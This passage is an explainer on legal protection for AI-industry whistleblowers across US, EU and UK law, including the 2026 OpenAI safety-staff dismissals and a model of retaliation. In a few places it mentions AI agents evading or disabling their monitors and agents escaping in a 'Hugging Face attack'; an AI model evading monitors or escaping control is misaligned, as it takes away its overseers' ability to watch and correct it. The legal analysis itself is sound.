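The bill went to the Senate's labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no later action on it. On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a faster route by submitting nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) states that the amendment, number 6115, "was ordered to lie on the table", which means it remains available for a senator to call up later. Judging by the numbering, senators had by then submitted more than 600 amendments to the same bill or to one another's proposals.

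That total is only a rough estimate, but the Congressional Record lists more than 200 amendments for 24 June alone, and a later issue shows senators still adding more on 13 July. On 20 August, Sayidali and colleagues still described a vote on the whistleblower amendment as something to hope for. To become law, the amendment would have to be included in the final bill that both chambers pass.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as a discussion draft without a bill number. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's whistleblower clause copies most of S.1792's procedure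 and remedies but defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, which leaves out unaddressed dangers and weak security.

The clause may still protect reports of dangers, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the Whistleblower Protection Act, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers. Congress wrote those paragraphs for government employees, so a court would have to decide what they mean at a private company. An employee who relied on them would be taking a risk.

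The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026) says these include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would leave general laws in force, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would still apply. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions count as regulating development. If SB 53's framework rules were blocked, employees could no longer report a breach of them as a violation of state law, although the draft would replace those rules with federal transparency rules.

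### What critics want to add to S.1792

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. Their concern is reasonable but somewhat overstated, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Still, the phrase would give company lawyers something to dispute, and no other federal whistleblower law contains it.

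They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Otherwise, a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection only if the breach also involved a federal violation or an unaddressed danger. Another proposal would cover people who test a developer's models under a written agreement but work for someone else.

Several proposals address pressures on employees that the bill does not remove. Gitau and colleagues would let an employee on a work visa stay in the country and work while her complaint is pending, since she may lose the right to stay if she loses her job. They would also forbid secrecy agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's rule does. Punishment within 90 days of a report would be presumed to be retaliation, and courts could issue temporary orders, as they can under SB 53.

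Whether back pay includes equity matters most for senior staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer earning that median receives half of it in equity and is out of work for a year, double back pay on her salary alone would be about $557,000, which only replaces the pay she lost. If the court also counted her equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. The bill does not specify whether equity counts, so Gitau and colleagues want it to mention equity explicitly.

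Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation and making deliberate retaliation a crime. Their most controversial proposal is probably to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This protection would not cover disclosing classified information. They acknowledge that US law has no precedent for letting employees go directly to the public.

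### The case for narrower protection

LawAI favours new legislation but shares the worry that an overly broad law would expose trade secrets and dangerous details. For example, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them, which would weaken the incentive to invest in research. These objections are weak against S.1792 as written, because it protects reports to the government and within the company, but they are much stronger against the proposal on going public.

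The words about an appropriate response may also be worth keeping. AI developers test models to find dangers, so a successful safety team will find them regularly. If every serious finding counted as an AI violation, employees could claim protection for reporting problems that their colleagues were already fixing. A clearer phrase, such as "failure to take reasonable steps", might preserve this limit while giving courts a more familiar standard.

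Employers outside the AI industry may object to the bill's breadth. It applies to almost any business, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that learn from data to improve their performance. A bank that uses such a system to assess loans could face claims, even though supporters present the bill as a protection for people at AI companies. An employee who expects to lose her job might also describe an ordinary disagreement as a danger to the public. The bill requires the danger to be specific and her belief to be reasonable, which should defeat the weakest claims, but the employer would usually have to pay for a lawyer first.

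Whistleblower protection has met less resistance than most AI regulation. LawAI notes that SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the broader California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That may be partly because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

### Three reports compared

Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco who works for a large, publicly traded AI developer sends a report to a federal law enforcement agency. SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley and S.1792 all cover reports to such an agency, but whether each would protect her depends on what she reports.

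| Report | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | S.1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Yes | Only if she reasonably suspects fraud or a breach of an SEC rule | Only if this also broke federal law or left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed |
| A model gives expert help with conventional explosives, and an attack might kill 20 people | No | Probably not | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately |
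| An AI agent keeps evading its monitors, but the company has broken no law | Yes, if she can reasonably foresee a catastrophe | Probably not | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately |

The skipped test is the easiest case in California. The tester can quote the framework and show that the company didn't follow it, without proving that the model is dangerous. If she worked in marketing, section 1102.5 would protect the same report. Under S.1792 she would have to explain what danger the missing test left unaddressed, because only state law makes the framework binding.

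The explosives case adapts an example from LawAI. It does not meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk test because 20 deaths are too few and conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons. Even if an attack could kill 200 people, SB 53 would not protect the employee unless the company had also broken its safety rules. Section 1102.5 would help only if the company had broken some other law. S.1792 would make the biggest difference, because a risk of 20 deaths is plainly a substantial danger and the test results make it specific.

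The evasive agent is harder to judge because, although SB 53 covers evading control, the tester also needs reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A log showing that the agent disabled a monitor would not establish this on its own. Her case would be stronger if she explained what the agent could reach if it escaped, such as hospital networks or payment systems, and how the harm could reach that scale. If her job did not involve safety risks, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect her report.

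Under S.1792, she would not need to estimate casualties, but the company could argue that adding another monitor was an appropriate response. She should therefore record what the company did after each warning and why she thinks the response was inadequate.

The reports about the explosives and the agent raise another problem if they contain trade secrets. S.1792 protects only "lawful" acts and gives no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Existing federal law does give immunity, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law. If a reported danger breaks no law, the company could argue that the report disclosed its secrets illegally and so isn't protected by the bill. Until Congress or a court settles this, the tester should have a lawyer check what she plans to send, and leave out technical details that the agency doesn't need to open an inquiry.

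## What European and British law protects

The European Union has one whistleblower law for many industries, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting that law and still uses its own, older system.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. An employee in Paris who loses her job over a report therefore sues under French law, which may give her more protection than the directive requires but must not give her less. Koivula and Koch's *Whistleblowing and the EU AI Act* reports that all member states had formally adopted the directive by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several national laws, including in their protection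 against retaliation.

The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, suppliers' staff, former workers and people who learned of the breach while applying for a job. Unlike SB 53, the directive applies whether or not the person's job involves safety.

A report under the directive goes through these steps:

1. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a covered area. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the breach may be one that is very likely to happen but hasn't yet. Conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts.
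2. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage people to try the company first if it can fix the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but she keeps her protection if she doesn't.
3. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and give the follow-up to an impartial person or department.
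4. Within three months, the recipient must tell her what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority can take six months in justified cases. If it lacks the power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report to one that has it.
5. If the company punishes her, she has to show only that she reported and that she suffered some harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

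The last step requires less of the employee than SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, however, the directive doesn't specify how strong the employer's proof must be.

Under the directive, an employee who reveals confidential information or trade secrets is not liable, even if she signed a secrecy agreement, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can remove her rights, including an agreement to take disputes to arbitration. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime to get the information, and the directive does not change the rules on classified information.

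### When an employee can go public

The directive protects someone who tells the press or the public only in these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the three or six months allowed.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
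- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

Being ignored by the company is not enough by itself. The three-month wait would end too late for the researcher whose employer plans to release a dangerous model in ten days, so she would have to rely on one of the other two situations. A risk of irreversible damage is easier to argue if the company is about to publish the model's weights than if it could still withdraw the model.

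She might also argue that no authority could act in time, but a general belief that regulators are slow or lack technical staff might not persuade a court. Under the directive, a low prospect of success must come from the particular circumstances of the case, and the directive's examples involve collusion and hidden evidence.

### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had to show that her report fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

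The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the amendments, shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postpone some of the act's other obligations, and this affects which breaches an employee can report.

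| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with some new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

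The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so an engineer who finds today that a hiring system fails to meet them probably has no breach of them to report.

Staff at the leading developers will mostly rely on the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers' duties include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to Kodama and Chen, these extra duties apply to models deployed in the EU whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, unless a waiver is granted by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

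Because the act requires developers to manage risk, a dangerous practice is more likely to be a reportable breach in the EU than in most of the United States. A tester can report that her company never checked whether a new model helps with cyberattacks, even if nobody has been harmed. If the company did check and sincerely judged the risk acceptable, her case is harder, because she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company's safeguards fell short of what the act requires.

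Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reports a risk from a model that a company uses only internally. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition might therefore exclude the OpenAI research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to that attack and to a similar incident at Anthropic. This disagreement may help an employee, because the employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the act applies.

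### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. People with a professional connection to a developer, including former employees and contractors, can use it.

The user describes the suspected breach in any official EU language and can attach documents. She doesn't have to give her name, even when she uses the tool's secure inbox to read updates and answer the office's questions. The inbox matters for technical reports because an investigator may need to ask which test she ran or where the company keeps its logs.

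Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to tell the user within fourteen whether it has the power to handle the case, and to give feedback on its response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the office on the tool's policies, so it is not neutral, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

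The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page does not give the number of reports received. The directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but it does not require this of the AI Office.

The office has a separate complaints tool for anyone who suspects a breach by certain providers or users of AI systems. An employee could easily confuse the two tools. Complaints made through the second are not anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

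The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, nevertheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could pass cases on to Brussels. They also found that Ireland, where several American developers have their European headquarters, had not yet named a specialist recipient for reports about AI.

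An employee has a practical reason to report to both the AI Office and a national authority. The directive's deadlines bind national authorities, while the AI Office has adopted similar ones voluntarily. If the office misses its deadline, a court might doubt that the employee has gained the right to go public. Her case would be stronger if a national authority had also failed to act in time.

People outside the EU can also use the tool, but AIWI warns that EU law does not protect them from retaliation. SB 53 wouldn't protect a safety tester in San Francisco who used it either, because the law's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign authorities.

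### What the code of practice promises

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has declined to sign and must show compliance in another way.

In the commitment on retaliation that Kodama and Chen quote, the code's signatories promise not to punish anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, provided the person obtained it while working for the signatory and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Forbidden punishments include dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile work environment. Signatories also promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and make it readily available. The code suggests publishing the policy online but does not require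 it.

This goes further than the directive in one respect, because the information must concern a systemic risk but need not reveal a breach of the law. The wording also has no geographical limit, so it seems to cover staff in both London and San Francisco. But the company makes this promise to regulators. An employee who loses her job can tell the AI Office that the company broke it, but she will usually need a national law that lets her sue to recover her job or lost pay.

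Kodama and Chen describe the commitment as covering reports to competent authorities. It also refers to people "publishing" information, but an employee would be unwise to assume that this protects those who go to the press.

### Britain's prescribed persons

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a breach of a legal obligation, in Britain or abroad, and a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The danger need not involve breaking a law or threaten a minimum number of people, so on this point British law protects AI staff more broadly than the directive or SB 53.

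Finding someone to tell is difficult. A worker can report to her employer or to a "prescribed person", a body that ministers have named to receive reports on particular subjects. According to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, there are over 60 of these, most of them named because they oversee a sector, often as its regulator. To report to a prescribed person, the worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit.

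Britain has no general AI regulator, and the closest entries on the government's list of prescribed people and bodies, in its November 2025 version, do not mention AI safety. These bodies could take some reports:

- The Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from people's activities at work. Read broadly, this could include building a dangerous model, though the executive mostly deals with physical workplaces.
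- The Information Commissioner covers breaches of data protection law.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online services regulated under the Online Safety Act.
- The Competition and Markets Authority covers sales of goods and services that harm consumers' interests.

According to the government's update history, an amending order added some bodies and changed the remits of others from 2 June 2026, so a worker should check the current list before choosing one. She can also report to her member of Parliament, who can question ministers but has no technical staff to examine a model.

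The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, would probably understand an employee's report best. But *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published under the institute's original name, describes a body for evaluation and research rather than a regulator. Unless ministers have prescribed the institute to receive such reports, a report to it counts as a wider disclosure, the same category as a report to a newspaper.

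Wider disclosures have to meet stricter conditions. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, another government guide, lists several situations in which the law may protect them. The worker may already have given much the same information to her employer or a prescribed person. There may be no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence. Or the failure may be exceptionally serious, a term the law leaves tribunals to interpret. In each case she must also have acted reasonably and not for personal gain.

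### An engineer in London and one in Paris

Suppose two engineers work for the same American developer, one on a British contract and the other on a French one. Both learn that the developer released a model in the EU without assessing whether it helps with cyberattacks, an assessment the AI Act requires. Both tell their managers, who do nothing.

| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | French law based on the EU directive | Employment Rights Act 1996 |
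| Report to the AI Office | Protected | Protected only if it qualifies as a wider disclosure |
| National recipient | The Défenseur des droits, or an authority with power over the matter | A prescribed person with a suitable remit |
| If she is dismissed | The employer must prove it had justified grounds | The report must be the main reason for the dismissal |

The engineer in Paris can send her report through the AI Office's tool and be confident that the law covers it. She can also contact the Défenseur des droits, an independent French authority that supports whistleblowers and forwards reports that fall outside its field. Even if the company had broken no rule, she might still be protected, because France's whistleblower law goes beyond the directive by covering threats to the general interest.

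The engineer in London can use the same tool, and a breach of the AI Act counts as a breach of a legal obligation under British law. She has already told her employer, so she meets one of the conditions for a wider disclosure. A tribunal would consider whether reporting to the AI Office was reasonable, partly on the basis of who received the information. A confidential report to the body that enforces the act should be much easier to defend than an interview with a newspaper. She could also go to the Health and Safety Executive, but she would have to explain why a missing cyberattack assessment falls within its remit. If her employer has signed the code of practice, she can remind it of its promise not to retaliate.

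The law governing an engineer's contract may matter as much as where she works. Kodama and Chen describe the directive as protecting people whose contracts are governed by EU law, as does AIWI. Koivula and Koch think it also protects people based in the EU with non-EU contracts and people outside the EU with EU contracts. If the Paris engineer has a Californian contract, she should ask a French lawyer about this before reporting. If the London engineer's contract is with an Irish subsidiary and governed by Irish law, she might have EU protection despite working in the UK.

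## Retaliation, anonymity and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A law against retaliation only helps an employee who can show that retaliation took place. Employers rarely admit it and can usually point to another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in the autumn of 2026, and the two sides have publicly disagreed about why.

### What each side says

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, each of them posted an account of what happened on X.

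| | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Worked on the attack investigation and on keeping advanced models open to monitoring | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
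| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to NPR, he says nobody told him which conversations with METR were at issue or put anything in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

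On 8 October they published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it they deny leaking to the technology news site The Information, which had reported on 1 September that some people doubted whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also deny any impropriety in their dealings with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

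Much of the letter is about OpenAI's future conduct. The three ask the company to keep its models monitorable, to honour its promise to host outside auditors and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those outside the company. They fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access. They also say that current employees are afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the statement also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.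 It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the three former employees' recommendations. The company added in its public statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

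More details came out later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones before dismissing them. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

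On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman with eleven sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

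As of the end of October, the press had reported no lawsuit or formal retaliation complaint by any of the three. California generally allows three years to bring a claim under section 1102.5, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of reported filings.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Both say OpenAI raised the handling of sensitive information. The three do not deny talking to outside safety researchers, and Korbak was supposed to. Wang's account supports OpenAI on one narrow point, because the reason she says she was given has nothing to do with METR.

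They disagree about whether anything confidential left the company and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. They may also disagree about what OpenAI told Korbak. He says the reason was METR, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. A few records would answer most of these questions:

- **The material that reached outside researchers.** An investigator would compare it with OpenAI's instructions on what METR and Redwood could see. Some Signal messages may be gone, but the people who received them can testify.
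- **The login records for the executive's mailbox, and Wang's request to IT.** OpenAI's case is much stronger if she kept reading the mailbox after her recruiting work ended.
- **The date the investigation began and what prompted it.** An inquiry into a leak to the press would be easier to defend than one that began just after a researcher criticised an executive.
- **OpenAI's treatment of other staff.** If colleagues used disappearing messages or shared similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

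OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence and may have legitimate reasons for keeping it private, including trade secrets, the privacy of other employees and the chance of a lawsuit. But it has asked the public to accept the findings of an investigation that nobody outside the company can check, so its statements are weak evidence about its motives. The researchers' accounts are also self-interested, and each covers only what that person saw or heard.

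The three may have no legal remedy even if they are right about the motive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and doubts that there should be one. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were acceptable.

The researchers would have a stronger claim if it were based on something they had said inside OpenAI. They would need to show that they had reported a violation of law or, as covered employees under SB 53, a catastrophic danger, and that the report contributed to their dismissal. Criticizing the company's safety culture would probably not be enough.

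### The executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and said it was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

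To judge whether the dismissal was retaliation, an investigator would want to know when the male employee complained, whether the people who judged his complaint were also promoting the launch, and what penalty OpenAI had imposed in comparable cases. The timing is suspicious, but someone can raise a valid concern and also mistreat a colleague. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, do not establish that the dismissal was retaliation. They argue that hardly anyone could prove that it was, and that this difficulty alone discourages other employees.

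### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A dismissal soon after a report may be a coincidence. If 20 safety employees at a company raise serious concerns in a year, and 5% of staff lose their jobs each year for unrelated reasons, on average one of the 20 will lose her job by chance. If the company also fires another of them in retaliation, the two dismissals will look the same from outside, and the company will deny retaliation in both cases.

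Managers can also have several motives at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He had also shared a document about safety planning with outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of only warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

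If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI would only have warned him about the leak if he had not also written the memo. Employers rarely tell an employee that criticism contributed to a dismissal. More often, a manager who already resents someone's criticism learns of a minor breach and finds it more serious than he otherwise would. He may sincerely believe that the breach is his only reason for the dismissal.

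Such breaches are easy to find under policies on sensitive information, because almost every technical fact about an AI developer's unreleased model is sensitive. Someone in Korbak's position had to discuss such facts with outsiders, and probably had to judge many times a week how much METR needed to know. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the OpenAI case concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. An evaluator investigating how agents escaped might well need to ask about that architecture, but the same information would be useful to an attacker.

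A company needs rules on such things, and a safety researcher can break them as badly as anyone else. But many people will break a broad rule, so managers can choose whom to punish. To show that the company enforced a rule selectively, an employee has to find colleagues who broke it without consequences. By then she has usually lost access to the company's messages, and those colleagues have good reason not to come forward.

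### How the burden of proof changes the result

A manager's motives are often uncertain, so a case can depend on who has to prove what. In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a violation of law to her manager and, in the same month, sends a work file to her personal email. The company dismisses her, citing the file. After hearing the evidence, a judge thinks it 70% likely that her report contributed to the dismissal, but 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her for the file alone.

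| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The report must be the main reason (Britain) | She probably loses, because the file would probably have been enough |
| The report must have contributed, and the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway (California and Sarbanes-Oxley) | She wins |
| The employer must prove justified grounds (EU directive) | It depends on how strong national law requires the proof to be |

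Clear and convincing evidence has no official percentage, but a 60% likelihood falls short on any usual reading. California courts apply this standard to claims under section 1102.5 and SB 53. The facts are the same in every row, yet a researcher with a mixed record might win in San Francisco and lose in London.

The rule also determines which side is hurt by missing evidence. If nobody kept notes of the meeting where managers decided on the dismissal, an employee in London has less to show a tribunal. In California the missing notes hurt the company, because it has to prove what it would have done without the employee's report.

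Small changes in wording can matter too. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after complaining that traders were pressing him to skew his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to. The appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025 because the trial judge had let the jury count a complaint that merely tended to affect the decision to dismiss him, which left Murray without a final judgment in his favour more than a decade after he lost his job.

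### Anonymity when three people have seen the document

An employee may prefer to avoid the question of proof by keeping her identity from the company. An anonymous hotline hides her name, but the content of her report may still identify her.

Most whistleblowers raise a concern inside the company first, so many have already made themselves the obvious suspect by the time they contact anyone outside. Suppose a test result that only three people have seen reaches a regulator, and one of the three had objected to the model's release in a meeting. If her managers think this makes her eight times as likely to have reported the result as either of the others, they will put the chance that she did it at 8 ÷ (8 + 1 + 1), or 80%.

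A company can also narrow the list by checking who opened or printed the file, or by giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording and seeing which version gets out. It may ask to inspect phones, as OpenAI reportedly did. Disappearing messages give an employee some protection from such a search, but they can look like an attempt to hide something, and they erase evidence that might have cleared her.

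An authority can accidentally help a company identify an employee who reported anonymously. If investigators ask for the log of one particular test, managers will know that the report came from someone who had seen that log. Investigators can protect the employee by asking for the logs of every test of that model, or for the same records from several companies, although this gives them more to read.

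An employee can make herself harder to identify by leaving out details that only a few people know and by waiting until more people have seen the document. If thirty people have read it, the suspicion on the one who objected falls from 80% to about 22% (8 ÷ 37). But waiting may be impossible when a release is days away, and an investigator may need the details she leaves out.

Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit. A company cannot retaliate for a report it does not know about, so an employee who stayed anonymous has to prove that her managers guessed she had reported. Section 1102.5 helps because it also protects anyone the employer believes has reported, including a colleague whom managers wrongly blame. If an employee expects to become the main suspect anyway, her lawyer may advise her to tell the company in writing that she has reported. She gives up her remaining anonymity, but the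 company can no longer claim that it did not know.

### Why an authority should sometimes act without a report

An authority's own habits also affect how safe it is to report. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study an authority that relies on reports from someone whom the wrongdoer can punish. Applied to an AI company, their model runs roughly as follows:

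1. A manager decides whether to hide a danger. He also lets his staff know what will happen to them if investigators arrive.
2. An employee who knows of the danger reports it or keeps quiet.
3. The authority may investigate. It is more likely to do so if it has received a report.
4. The manager sees whether investigators come but cannot see whether anyone reported. If they come, he carries out his threat.

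If an authority investigates only when it receives a report, an investigation proves that someone reported. A manager can therefore threaten to punish staff if investigators appear. If the threat works, nobody reports, so investigators never appear and the manager never has to punish anyone. To the authority, the company appears to have no complaints.

Occasional investigations without a report disrupt this arrangement, because investigators will sometimes arrive when everyone has kept quiet. The manager then has to punish loyal employees or reveal that he was bluffing. Reporting also adds less danger, since employees who keep quiet may be punished too. The authority should not act on every report, because the more closely its actions follow the reports it receives, the more the manager can learn from its actions.

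### A team of three

A simplified version of the model shows how much this can matter. Let s be the chance of an investigation after a report and t the chance without one. If there is an investigation, the manager punishes all three members of a team, because he can't tell which of them reported. The punishment does R units of harm to each. Each member gains v from seeing the danger investigated and w from having done the right thing, whatever comes of it. A member whose colleagues are silent will report if

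w + (s − t)(v − R) > 0.

To silence the team, the manager has to threaten a punishment greater than

v + w ÷ (s − t).

This threshold rises as s and t get closer together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that v is 10, w is 20, and the manager gains 100 from hiding the danger but loses 150 if an investigation finds it. Suppose also that punishing people hurts him as much as it hurts them, because he has to replace staff and may face lawsuits.

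| | Authority acts on every report and never otherwise (s = 1, t = 0) | Authority acts on 80% of reports and investigates 40% of the time without one (s = 0.8, t = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment needed to silence the team | 30 each | 60 each |
| Manager hides the danger and silences the team | 100 | 100 − 0.4 × (150 + 180) = −32 |
| Manager hides the danger and makes no threat | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 0.8 × 150 = −20 |
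| Manager fixes the danger | 0 | 0 |

The manager does best under the first policy by hiding the danger and frightening the team, but under the second he does best by fixing the danger, and no one has to report anything. If he could not retaliate, the first policy would work well and waste no effort on unprompted investigations. That may be why it seems natural to officials who have never dealt with intimidation.

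Investigating 40% of the time when there is no report would be expensive, but in this example about 33% is enough. Stronger penalties for retaliation would reduce the rate needed. If the law doubled what it costs the manager to punish someone, for instance through larger awards to employees, the rate would fall to about 24%.

Deliberately ignoring one report in five is harder to defend, especially if the report is about a possible mass-casualty attack, and the authority doesn't have to do so here. If it acts on every report and still investigates 40% of the time when there is no report, the manager ends up at −12 by hiding the danger and silencing the team, so he still prefers to fix it. This policy is better for the gravest dangers, although it leaves less margin for error.

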